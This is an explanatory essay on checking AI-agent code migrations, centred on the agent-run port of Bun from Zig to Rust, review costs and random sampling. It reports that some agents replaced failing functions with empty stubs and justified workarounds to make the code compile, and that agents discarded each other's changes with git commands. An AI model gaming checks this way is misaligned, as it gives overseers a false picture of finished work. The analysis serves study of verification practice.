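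A proof also depends on how accurately the formulas describe the real programs. In August 2026, Blain ran 49 programs by other authors that an earlier version of the tool had proved equivalent. In 24 of them, a real COBOL system gave a different value for a variable that the proof covered. The tool's formulas use exact numbers without rounding, so a method like this would miss the refund that is off by a cent.

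Loops are another obstacle, because bounded model checking, a common method, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times (*ConVer*, 2026). If the limit is ten, a proof about code that loops over the items on an invoice covers at most ten items. The formula to be checked also grows quickly in programs with many functions. *ConVer* verifies each function against a short statement of what it must do, then uses that statement in place of the function's code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses language models to write proofs for a proof checker, and these proofs need not be limited to a fixed number of loop steps. It applies this method to changes that a compiler makes, which are much smaller than a migration.

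A proof tool can also report success without comparing anything. VERT's records contain 90 passes from a model checker, and Hassnain found that none of those runs reached the comparison. One passing translation computes hexagonal numbers. For an input of 3, the C program returns 15 and the Rust version returns 9. A reviewer can guard against this by planting an obvious fault and confirming that the tool reports it.

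In the billing program, the function that chooses a tax rate is a good candidate for a proof because it is short and has no loops or database calls. A proof for the refund split would need formulas that model each language's rounding. Differential testing is more practical for the code that assembles invoices from the database.

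## How was the port of Bun from Zig to Rust checked?

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, installs the packages they need and runs their tests. Developers now download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, and in May 2026 he had agents port Bun to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran largely on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

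The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. The port to Rust took 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Model usage before the merge cost around $165,000 at list prices.

The port was meant to reduce memory bugs. In Zig, the programmer decides when the program frees memory, and Bun kept crashing or leaking because some code freed memory twice, never freed it, or freed it while other code was still using it. Rust's compiler rejects most mistakes of this kind.

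Sumner made the result easier to check by asking for Rust that looked as if a program had converted it from Zig, and leaving improvements for later. Anyone who knew the old code could compare the two versions. Bun's tests also helped, because they are written in TypeScript and work with either version.

### Guides, a trial and two reviewers per change

Before any agent translated code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust. This produced a porting guide of about 600 lines, according to Gergely's Pragmatic Engineer newsletter issue *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Agents then went through the data structures and proposed how long each piece of memory had to stay valid. Two reviewing agents checked every proposal, and Sumner read over the guide and the proposals.

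An outsider later counted 2,253 entries in the memory table. The notes in *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) come from studying the pull request with AI research agents in the two days after the merge. They include much that Sumner's account omits, but they are less reliable, and an earlier revision wrongly said that the team had skipped an important fix.

The trial covered three files. For each, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others compared it with the Zig original and the guides, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner then started the same procedure on all 1,448 files. Within about two minutes, the agents were undoing each other's work. One ran a command that sets aside unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third discarded everything. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four working copies of the repository.

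Each reviewing agent saw the change without the author's reasoning and was instructed to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. The bug was in how Bun closes a channel to another program on Windows. The closing happens in the background and uses memory that must stay allocated until it finishes, but the Rust code freed that memory immediately. The background routine would then have used the freed memory and freed it again.

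### 16,000 compiler errors

None of the translated code worked at first. After agents had worked out the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script saved the errors to files, grouped by component, and the agents worked through them in roughly 12 hours.

A compiler is a useful check because an agent's explanations can't make it accept an error, but it will accept an empty function in place of a working one. Some agents took the instruction to make everything compile as permission to replace the failing functions with stubs. Others left workarounds in the code, with long comments explaining why they were acceptable. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and reports that both practices stopped within a few hours.

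He handled most problems this way, by changing the agents' instructions and letting them redo the work. With a million lines of code, he could not have corrected each stub by hand. The method depends on somebody noticing the pattern, and he spent most of the 11 days reading what the workflows produced.

### From the first crash to build 54202

The first complete program crashed as soon as it started. Once it could run a single test file, agents began taking about 100 random test files at a time, fixing the failures and passing each fix to two reviewers. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times before the team moved on to CI.

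CI started on 8 May, and 972 test files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. These failures were good evidence that the suite was testing the Rust port, because the old Zig program would not have failed that many files. Two days later 23 files were failing, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux.

CI covered Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. Sumner's published build records show that builds 54012, 54017 and 54033 passed on all six platforms, but later changes broke something again. The four builds just before 54202 each failed on every platform. Build 54202 passed on all six at 12:23 a.m. on 14 May, and he merged the port that day. Anyone checking the merge would want to know what had changed since those last failures, and they would have had little to read because the final four commits on the branch added only 219 lines in total.

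| Platform | Test files | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 (Linux), x64 | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14, arm64 | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019, x64 | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

He gives counts only for these three platforms. Windows ran 5% fewer tests than Debian but 27% fewer assertions, and he doesn't explain the difference. It may be unrelated to the port, since some tests apply to only one system. Counts from the old Zig version on the same machines would show whether the gap existed before the port.

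Sumner also reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests, which leaves open whether agents edited any. Hulk in Public's *I've Given Up on Bun* quotes the pull request's claim that the port passes Bun's "pre-existing test suite on all platforms". Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* cites critics who objected that some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by xiphias2, one developer pointed to a test with an added pause. A pause can hide a new timing fault or steady a test that was always unreliable.

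At least one of the test edits was reasonable. A test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old parser ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to track unfinished function calls. The Rust parser needed less stack and read the file, so the test failed. According to michaellady, a commit in the last 48 hours adjusted this kind of test, and another reversed test changes that had done more than add tests. So the suite at the merge was close but not identical to the old one, and comparing the two test by test would show where they differ.

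Techzine reports that the merge removed only a few thousand lines, so most of the Zig source must still have been in the repository. Sumner's account doesn't mention a build with that source removed, which would test whether Rust had replaced it. The port didn't change the C++ code, which made up about 20% of Bun.

### What did the human do?

Sumner read the workflows' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He reviewed the pull request mainly by checking that the reviewers caught discrepancies between the Zig and the Rust and held the code to the two guides. He also compared "a lot of the code" side by side himself, though he doesn't say how much. Before merging, he confirmed that CI was running the tests and not skipping them, and tried a number of commands on his own machine.

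According to michaellady, no other person approved the pull request. One engineer could not have read all of it in 11 days, so agents were the only readers of most of the new lines before the merge.

The Rust code went into the main branch and then into a preview version, but ordinary users still got the Zig version in Bun's regular releases until August.

### The 19 known regressions

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The port was designed for side-by-side comparison, but a reader comparing the two versions is likely to miss such faults because the lines match.

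In one case, the Zig program called a function inside an assertion, a statement that something must be true. The function registered a file for hot reloading, which updates a page in the browser while the developer edits it, and the assertion checked the number the function returned. Zig's "assert" is an ordinary function, so the call inside it always runs. The Rust version used "debug_assert!", which the compiler removes, along with everything inside it, from release builds, the versions meant for users. As a result, hot reloading worked in debug builds but broke for some React projects in the release build.

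A text search for every "debug_assert!" that contains a function call would have shown a reviewer this line. A test would also have caught the bug, but only if it ran a release build and reloaded the right kind of React page.

Another regression came from a number that nobody filled in. Bun keeps long file names in a main list, and when that is full it adds overflow blocks. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names. The Rust version had blocks of 64, with a comment saying that the value was a stand-in until a later phase. The published figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

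8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 ≈ 8.4 million names before the port

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names after it

Some real projects exceeded the new limit and triggered a second mistake, an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. No one had triggered it in the Zig version because the old limit was too high to reach. Rust detected the invalid access and stopped the program.

Comparing the constants in the two versions would have caught the wrong block size, and so would a search for words like "stand-in" and "until". A search for "todo!", the standard marker the agents used for blocked work, would have missed it. michaellady found none of those markers left at the merge. An ordinary functional test would also have passed unless it loaded more than 270,272 names.

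Differential testing is good at catching the remaining examples. When Bun converted certain text data to a string, the Zig code ignored a leftover odd byte at the end, while the Rust library function crashed. A fuzzer that fed both versions data of random lengths would have found this almost at once. The interactive update command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Comparing the two programs' printed output would reveal this error.

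The team still had the Zig program and could have compared its results with the Rust build's. According to michaellady, the workflows did not record the Zig build's results for this purpose and used the existing tests to judge behaviour. The agents did check one class of fault thoroughly. Rust lets the compiler assume that nothing else will change an object while a function has exclusive access to it, but calls back into JavaScript could break that assumption and leave the program with an out-of-date value. The agents listed 277 suspicious places and kept 73 after review. They read the compiled machine code and confirmed that the compiler had produced wrong code in 23 of them. Two days after the merge, michaellady found fixes for 22.

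### If the tests were good enough, why did the old Bun have so many bugs?

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, makes his main technical objection about Bun's tests. They had missed the memory bugs that Sumner gives as the reason for leaving Zig, so Kelley sees no reason to trust the same tests to check a million lines of what he calls unreviewed code.

I think the objection is half right. To check a port, the tests only have to detect where the new program behaves differently from the old one, and they clearly detected many differences. But the suite could also miss any kind of fault in Rust that it had missed in Zig, and it did miss the 19 regressions.

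 The Rust compiler closes part of that gap, because it rejects many memory mistakes whether or not a test exists for them.

Sumner wrote that a change of this size could not avoid regressions, and he relied on the reviewing agents as well as the tests. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on similar grounds, arguing that the guides, the trial and the staged testing amount to engineering, not typing one prompt and hoping. No person read most of the code, so calling it "unreviewed" is accurate only if agents don't count as reviewers.

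Kelley and Sumner also disagree about fuzzing. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed Bun's programming interfaces around the clock before the port. Kelley writes that the team had told him and his colleagues that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true at different times, and neither writer gives dates.

Kelley has a stake in the argument too, since the port reflects on Zig, his language, and he says the relationship with Bun had already broken down. His other technical complaints are that Zig could have delivered much of the speed-up and the smaller program file. These concern how much credit Rust deserves and have little bearing on whether the port behaves like the original.

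### How much of the new code does the compiler check?

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler cannot verify as safe. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the team generated with AI a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become ordinary checked code and that about 4,000 would have to stay, many of them because Bun calls C and C++ libraries. In July, Sumner said about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, and 78% of the blocks were a single line.

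In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time Bun user, takes the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the port did not deliver the memory safety that was its purpose. Sumner answers that a faithful copy of the Zig code was bound to start this way and that the number should fall. The Zig code also had no marker to search for, so nobody could list its risky lines. Being able to list them helps reviewers, although one bad unsafe line can still corrupt memory that the checked code relies on.

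Functions that should be marked unsafe but aren't are a more serious problem, because they make the count look better than it should. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a report, filed days after the merge, about a function that could leave a program holding a reference to memory that no longer existed. Callers could trigger this without writing "unsafe" anywhere. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which raises the count but labels the function correctly. In its own audit, Bun acknowledges that some functions were wrongly treated as safe and puts fixing them first. The team now also runs part of the code in CI under Miri, a tool that detects this kind of error while a Rust program runs.

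### Production use before the release

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code's typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) checked whether his own copy of Claude Code used the Rust version. It contained the names of 563 Rust source files and the version string "Bun v1.4.0", when the latest release was 1.3.14.

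This shows that the new code was in real use, so a serious fault in the parts Claude Code depends on would probably have been noticed. It is weaker evidence about the parts Claude Code doesn't use.

Prisma, an outside company, put the port into production on its hosting service. It had earlier run into a memory leak and database connections that stayed dead after a paused machine woke up. For the leak, the same script ran on both Bun 1.3.14 and the Rust preview, a small differential test. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the rewrite handled the old failures "perfectly". Such tests show that old bugs are gone, but they weren't designed to find new ones.

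### What can outsiders verify?

Bun's code and tests are public, so outsiders can check more here than in a company's private migration.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The merge added about a million lines | GitHub's figure, as michaellady gives it, is 1,009,257, or 15 fewer than Sumner's |
| The merged version passes the suite | Anyone can run the tests on that commit |
| The code had 13,365 unsafe blocks | Bun published the search command that produced the count |
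| Claude Code ships with the Rust version | Willison confirmed it on his own copy |
| The tests were running and not skipped | Sumner's own check, along with the counts he published |
| A person read a lot of the code | Sumner's word |
| There were 19 regressions | Public issue numbers for the ones he describes, and his word for the total |
| The model usage cost about $165,000 | Token counts that only Anthropic can confirm |

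Some records that would help in checking the port are needlessly hard to find. michaellady reports that the team deleted the porting guide, the memory table and its lists of known differences from the main branch just before the merge. One list contained 26 differences between the Zig and Rust code, four of them rated high. The merge also combined thousands of commits into one, so the main branch's history doesn't show which changes the reviewers rejected or reversed.

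Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the cost also appears to leave out the CI machines and the work by agents and Anthropic employees after the merge. He calculates that if that work cost $10,000 a day, a rate he guessed, the total by late July would be approaching $800,000. Checking continued long after the 11 days, which matters to anyone budgeting a migration.

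### From the merge to version 1.4.3

In the first two days after the merge, michaellady counted 22 further commits and classed five as bug fixes, including one for a crash when a background worker shut down. Another commit came from a security review with 36 findings. The team dropped three of the automatic fixes from that review because two introduced new memory faults and the third did not fix the vulnerability.

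By July, Sumner had completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. The team had also set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript and CSS. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which people review.

The release took longer than the port. Sumner had announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but that date and a series of later ones listed by Piirainen passed without a release. Lockwood counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's own bot on 27 July, nearly twice as many as on 9 July. By mid-August, Piirainen saw more than 5,000 open pull requests in total. Not all of them concern the port, but each still needs checking.

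The first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August. The release post, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports that Bun now passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program it aims to replace. Those tests are valuable evidence because the Node.js project wrote them, so neither Bun's team nor its agents chose what they check. The post also reports that Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, but it attributes the drop to changes in memory management and related code, so the figure isn't evidence about the translation.

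*Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 issues on 10 October. It doesn't separate faults caused by the port from older bugs or faults in new features, so the July figure of 19 is still the only published total for the port. The release also adds a type checker that the team ported from another project. The evidence offered for the type checker is again that it passes a test suite, in this case all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

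## What would it cost to read every line?

A reviewer who trusts neither the work report nor the tests can still read the code. How long that takes depends on how fast people can read code and still notice mistakes.

### How fast can people read code carefully?

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM inspected programs. Four people (a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester) each studied the code alone, then went through it together, covering every branch at least once. For operating-system code, they covered about 125 lines an hour in preparation and about 150 in the meeting. A team inspecting a business program at Aetna, an insurance company, covered 709 lines an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting.

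A line meant an instruction or a declaration, so comments did not count. An error meant anything that would cause a malfunction or keep the program from meeting its specification. Inspectors also noted smaller problems, and one sample report lists a comment that needs expanding.

At Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 82% of the known errors, and unit tests found the rest. No more turned up in six months of use. In a systems project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Neither figure counts errors that nobody found. Fagan observed that most teams find fewer errors after two hours, and advised at most two two-hour sessions a day.

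Most teams later switched to lighter reviews, in which colleagues read a change on their own screens. In a ten-month study that ended in May 2006, fifty developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product this way. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that they held 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, but it doesn't define a line. The review tool recorded the lines, the hours and whatever the reviewers logged as defects.

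Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, and at most 400, at a speed below 300 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

These limits are less firm than they look. An employee of the company that sold the review tool wrote the article, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Large changes may have fewer defects per line to find, for example when a developer renames something in a hundred files. The average review covered 1,280 lines, so either a few enormous reviews raised the average or Cisco's developers often went well past the recommended maximum. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) has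 a better basis for judging what reviewers missed, because it combines data from several hundred inspections with later test results. It also relates effort per thousand lines to how well the inspection worked.

The 2026 studies of agent-written code discussed below count comments, approvals and delays but do not time the reading, so the estimate that follows uses the older reading speeds.

### The bill for a million lines

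The port of Bun added 1,009,272 lines. The table assumes that an engineer can read carefully for four hours a day, which is Fagan's limit, on 220 days a year, and costs $100 an hour.

| | At 200 lines an hour | At 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for one reader | 5,046 | 2,019 |
| Years for one reader | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Cost | $505,000 | $202,000 |
| Readers needed to finish in 11 days | 115 | 46 |
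| Hours if two people read every line | 10,093 | 4,037 |

The port took 11 days and used about $165,000 of model usage. Reading the result once would cost between 1.2 and 3 times that amount. The port had other costs too, so the true ratio is somewhat lower. Matching the 11 days would be harder than covering the cost, because few companies could find 46 qualified readers, let alone 115.

A full review could take longer than this. A reader also needs to read the original Zig code to judge whether the Rust does the same thing, and the 535,496 lines of Zig add 2,677 hours at the slower speed. Corrections would add about 16,000 hours at Fagan's allowance of 16 hours of rework per thousand lines. Agents can now make most corrections, but someone still has to check them.

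A full four-person inspection would cost far more. Fagan puts it at 90 to 100 person-hours for systems code, apparently per thousand lines, which comes to more than $9 million for the whole port. The meetings may not be worth it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people found most defects while preparing alone, and another in which detection did not differ significantly with and without meetings.

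Other factors could lower these figures. The million lines probably include comments and blank lines, which Fagan didn't count. If they make up a quarter of the lines, every figure in the table falls by a quarter. Code that agents translated line by line may also be quicker to follow, although Bun's hot-reloading fault was in a line that looked just like the original.

A reader of a finished migration would also find fewer mistakes per hour than Fagan's inspectors did. The inspectors read code that had compiled but had not yet been tested. After 12,000 tests have passed, most of the easy mistakes are gone, but the code takes just as long to read.

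### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had just started with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They measured how each developer's monthly output changed after starting, then subtracted the colleagues' change over the same months. Developers chose when to start, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.

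Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of that increase. The researchers' main estimate, which is more cautious, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave smaller effects that were not significant at the 5% level.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

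| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, but leaves no evidence of having done so.

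These changes were small, with the median pull request growing from 35 to 61 lines, far below Cisco's limit of 200. Reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes even though a typical one would take less than twenty minutes to read carefully. A million-line migration would take much longer to read with the same care.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The missing review may still have been useful, because these measures don't capture unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output.

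### How closely do people read agents' changes?

Public projects show even less evidence of human reading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human involvement. The study counted a silent approval as no review, so the human share is probably higher.

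In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much evaluation takes place.

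In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of changes that developers made with AI, 79% of merged changes received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with little stake in the codebase got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI, where human reviewers have written fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request since early 2024. The rate for changes not written by AI fell nearly to the rate for AI-written ones. Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, since a long routine change may need few.

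Developers describe stricter habits than these. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. More than half said that working through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, but only 28.5% said so for a colleague's change. The survey and the repository studies cover different people, so they don't prove that developers break their own rules. But a manager should not assume that reviewers who ask for more evidence will have time to examine it.

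Review also seems to get worse when code is complex or a change touches many files. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but telling them that an AI or a human had written the revision had no clear effect. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites research in which the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files.

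In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change for reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. The researchers read 300 of these reviews and settled on the first explanation because reviewers often argued with the notes. This may not hold for agents, which can write fluent notes without rechecking their work.

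It is also unclear how much extra work an agent's change creates for its reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds at their company, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Size is a poor guide to how much effort teams will spend. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the number of comments and the time to merge from a change's size, description and project, with only modest success. The 5,046 hours are what a careful reading of the port would take, and a real team may spend a very different amount of time.

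### What reading finds that tests miss

Reviewers mostly find problems other than bugs. Farrag cites a study of industrial and student reviews in which most defects made the code harder to understand or change but didn't affect the program's visible behavior. Tests catch almost none of these problems, such as those in the Rust versions of cmark that copied the C code statement by statement.

A reader who knows the project can also notice what a change left out. Farrag checked 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The method misses many such references, so the real share is likely higher. In one case, an agent had documented one way of running an evaluation, and the reviewer pointed out that users more often ran another function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. In a migration, a reader might notice that an agent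 has written four separate functions for rounding money. All four may be correct today, but someone will have to find and edit each one at the next tax change.

Tests often miss security faults because the program still gives the right answers. Suppose the old billing program checked secret login tokens using a function that always takes the same time, and the agent replaced it with an ordinary comparison that stops at the first wrong character. Both programs accept the same tokens, so differential testing finds nothing. But an attacker who can measure the response times precisely enough may be able to work out a valid token one character at a time.

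Some evidence suggests that generated code needs this kind of attention. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that AI models produced more vulnerable code than people did, on average, in both Python and Java, though those models are now old. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

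Reading the code also gives the team someone who understands the program. In the survey, 29.3% of practitioners said that unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who said so about human-written changes. If nobody has read the new billing program, an engineer may have to read it for the first time while trying to repair it during an outage.

### Choosing what to read

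An owner who can't pay for everything can compare the likely benefit of reading each part with its cost. Reading a part is worthwhile if

p × s × d > c,

where p is the probability that it contains a serious defect that the other checks missed, s is reviewer sensitivity (the probability that the reader notices the defect), d is the damage that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of reading.

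The billing program's parser turns order files into data, and its authentication module controls who may log in. This example uses invented numbers for both and assumes, as before, that an hour of reading covers 200 lines and costs $100.

| | Parser | Authentication module |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Cost of reading (c) | $6,000 | $750 |
| Probability of a missed defect (p) | 10% | 5% |
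| Reviewer sensitivity (s) | 50% | 40% |
| Damage avoided (d) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected benefit (p × s × d) | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The parser is more likely to contain a defect, and the reader is more likely to notice it, but reading the whole parser still costs six times the expected benefit. The owner would do better to spend the money on fuzzing the old and new parsers against each other. For the authentication module, the expected benefit of reading every line is more than ten times the cost.

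Nobody knows the true probabilities, so it helps to calculate how high the chance of a missed defect must be for reading the code to be worthwhile. The threshold is 0.375% for the authentication module and 60% for the parser, so an owner can be quite unsure of the actual chances and still choose correctly.

Reading the authentication module at 500 lines an hour would cost $300, saving $450, but if the faster pace cut reviewer sensitivity from 40% to 25%, the expected benefit would fall by $3,750. A second reader is worth paying for here. If the two miss defects independently, the second adds $6,000 of expected benefit for $750. In practice they will tend to miss the same hard-to-spot defects, so the real gain is smaller.

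The answer for a whole module may not hold for every line in it. Suppose customers upload the order files themselves, and 600 lines of the parser are in unsafe blocks, where a mistake could let an attacker take over the server. Even if the chance of such a mistake is only 2%, with the same 50% sensitivity and damage of $500,000, reading those lines has an expected benefit of $5,000 and costs $300.

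The estimate of damage should include future maintenance as well as failures. If the parser is badly organised, it might take an extra 150 hours of engineering over the next few years, which would cost $15,000. A reader can notice this without reading all 12,000 lines, because agents following the same instructions tend to repeat the same habits. Spending two hours reading 400 lines would cost $200. If there is a 30% chance that the structure is bad and a 90% chance that the reader notices, the expected benefit is $4,050, provided the owner is willing to send the parser back.

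## How much can a random sample show?

A random sample supports conclusions about the whole program because every part had the same chance of being selected. A reviewer who reads only the riskiest code learns little about the rest. Auditors and factory inspectors developed methods for random sampling decades ago, and most of these methods also work for code.

### What to sample, and when to draw it

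The reviewer first picks a sampling unit, which is the thing to count. In the billing migration it could be a file, a function, a test or a claim in the work report. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide for American accountants, warns that large units waste effort. An auditor who samples whole invoices instead of invoice lines has to check every line on each invoice selected. Functions are usually better units than files for the same reason.

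Sampling saves almost no work when there are few units. In one of AICPA's examples, a population of 50 requires a sample of 45. If a work report contains 50 claims, the reviewer may as well check them all.

A sample can only reveal faults in items on the list it came from. The AICPA gives the example of a company that ships goods without billing for them. An auditor can find this fault by sampling shipments, but not by sampling bills. Similarly, a sample of Rust functions contains only what the agent wrote, so to find a forgotten feature, the reviewer has to sample functions from the old Python program and look for each in the new code.

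The reviewer should draw the sample after the agent has delivered a fixed commit. If the agent knew which functions the reviewer would read, it might take more care over those, and the result would not hold for the others. A script can list the functions in the delivered commit and pick from them at random, using a seed that the reviewer chooses after delivery. Recording the seed lets anyone repeat the draw.

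Picking functions by eye is not random, because people tend to avoid long or dull ones. Taking every tenth function can also bias the sample. AICPA describes a payroll that lists workers in crews of ten, each with one leader, so a sample of every tenth name contains either only leaders or no leaders. Translated code can have a similar layout, for example if every module starts with a set-up function.

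The reviewer also needs to decide beforehand what counts as a defect, such as any change in behaviour that the owner has not approved. The AICPA tells auditors that an item they cannot examine ordinarily counts as a failure. Similarly, a function too tangled to follow would ordinarily count as a defect, since replacing it with an easier one would bias the sample towards simple code.

### What a clean sample rules out

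Suppose that a share p of the functions is defective. A function drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n functions are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If the reviewer reads n functions and finds no defect, any value of p that would make this result rarer than 5% is implausible. The highest plausible value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 299, p is 0.997%, so 299 clean functions support the claim, at 95% confidence, that under 1% are defective. The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can only conclude that its risk is below about 3%.

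The 95% describes how the method performs over many migrations. If exactly 1% of the functions in each migration were defective, about one in 20 migrations would still pass. A defect rate under 1% can also mean many defects. If a reviewer checks 299 of the 12,000 billing tests and finds all of them sound, as many as 119 tests in the whole suite may be broken.

Each defect found in the sample raises the limit. For a sample of 300 items, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces the auditors' figures, gives a limit of 1.0% with no defects, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two.

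The limit is deliberately pessimistic, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose 299 functions are sampled from each of ten large modules of equal size, and all are clean. Each module has a limit of 1%, so averaging the ten limits gives 1% for the program, but pooling all 2,990 functions gives a limit of 0.1%.

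Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can lead to bad decisions later, and recommend combining the sample with prior knowledge. Suppose a reviewer's earlier experience amounts to 100 functions, two of them defective. Adding the sample's 299 clean functions gives an estimated defect rate of 2 in 399, or 0.5%. If the earlier migrations were similar, this estimate is more useful than the cautious limit of 1% for deciding what else to read.

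### Sampling from 1,448 files

The formula above treats the codebase as so large that reading some of it leaves the rest unchanged. For a smaller one, the probability that a sample of n units out of N contains none of D defective ones is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The Bun port translated 1,448 files. If 15 were defective, a random sample of 261 would miss all of them with a probability of 4.99%. So 261 clean files rule out 15 or more defective files at 95% confidence, leaving at most 14, or just under 1%.

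The simpler formula gives 288 files, so the correction removes only 27. For the same reason, a much larger codebase hardly needs a larger sample. When auditors will tolerate a 5% failure rate and expect about 1%, AICPA gives a sample size of 87 for a population of 500 and 93 for a population of 100,000. Sampling therefore saves the most work on the largest migrations.

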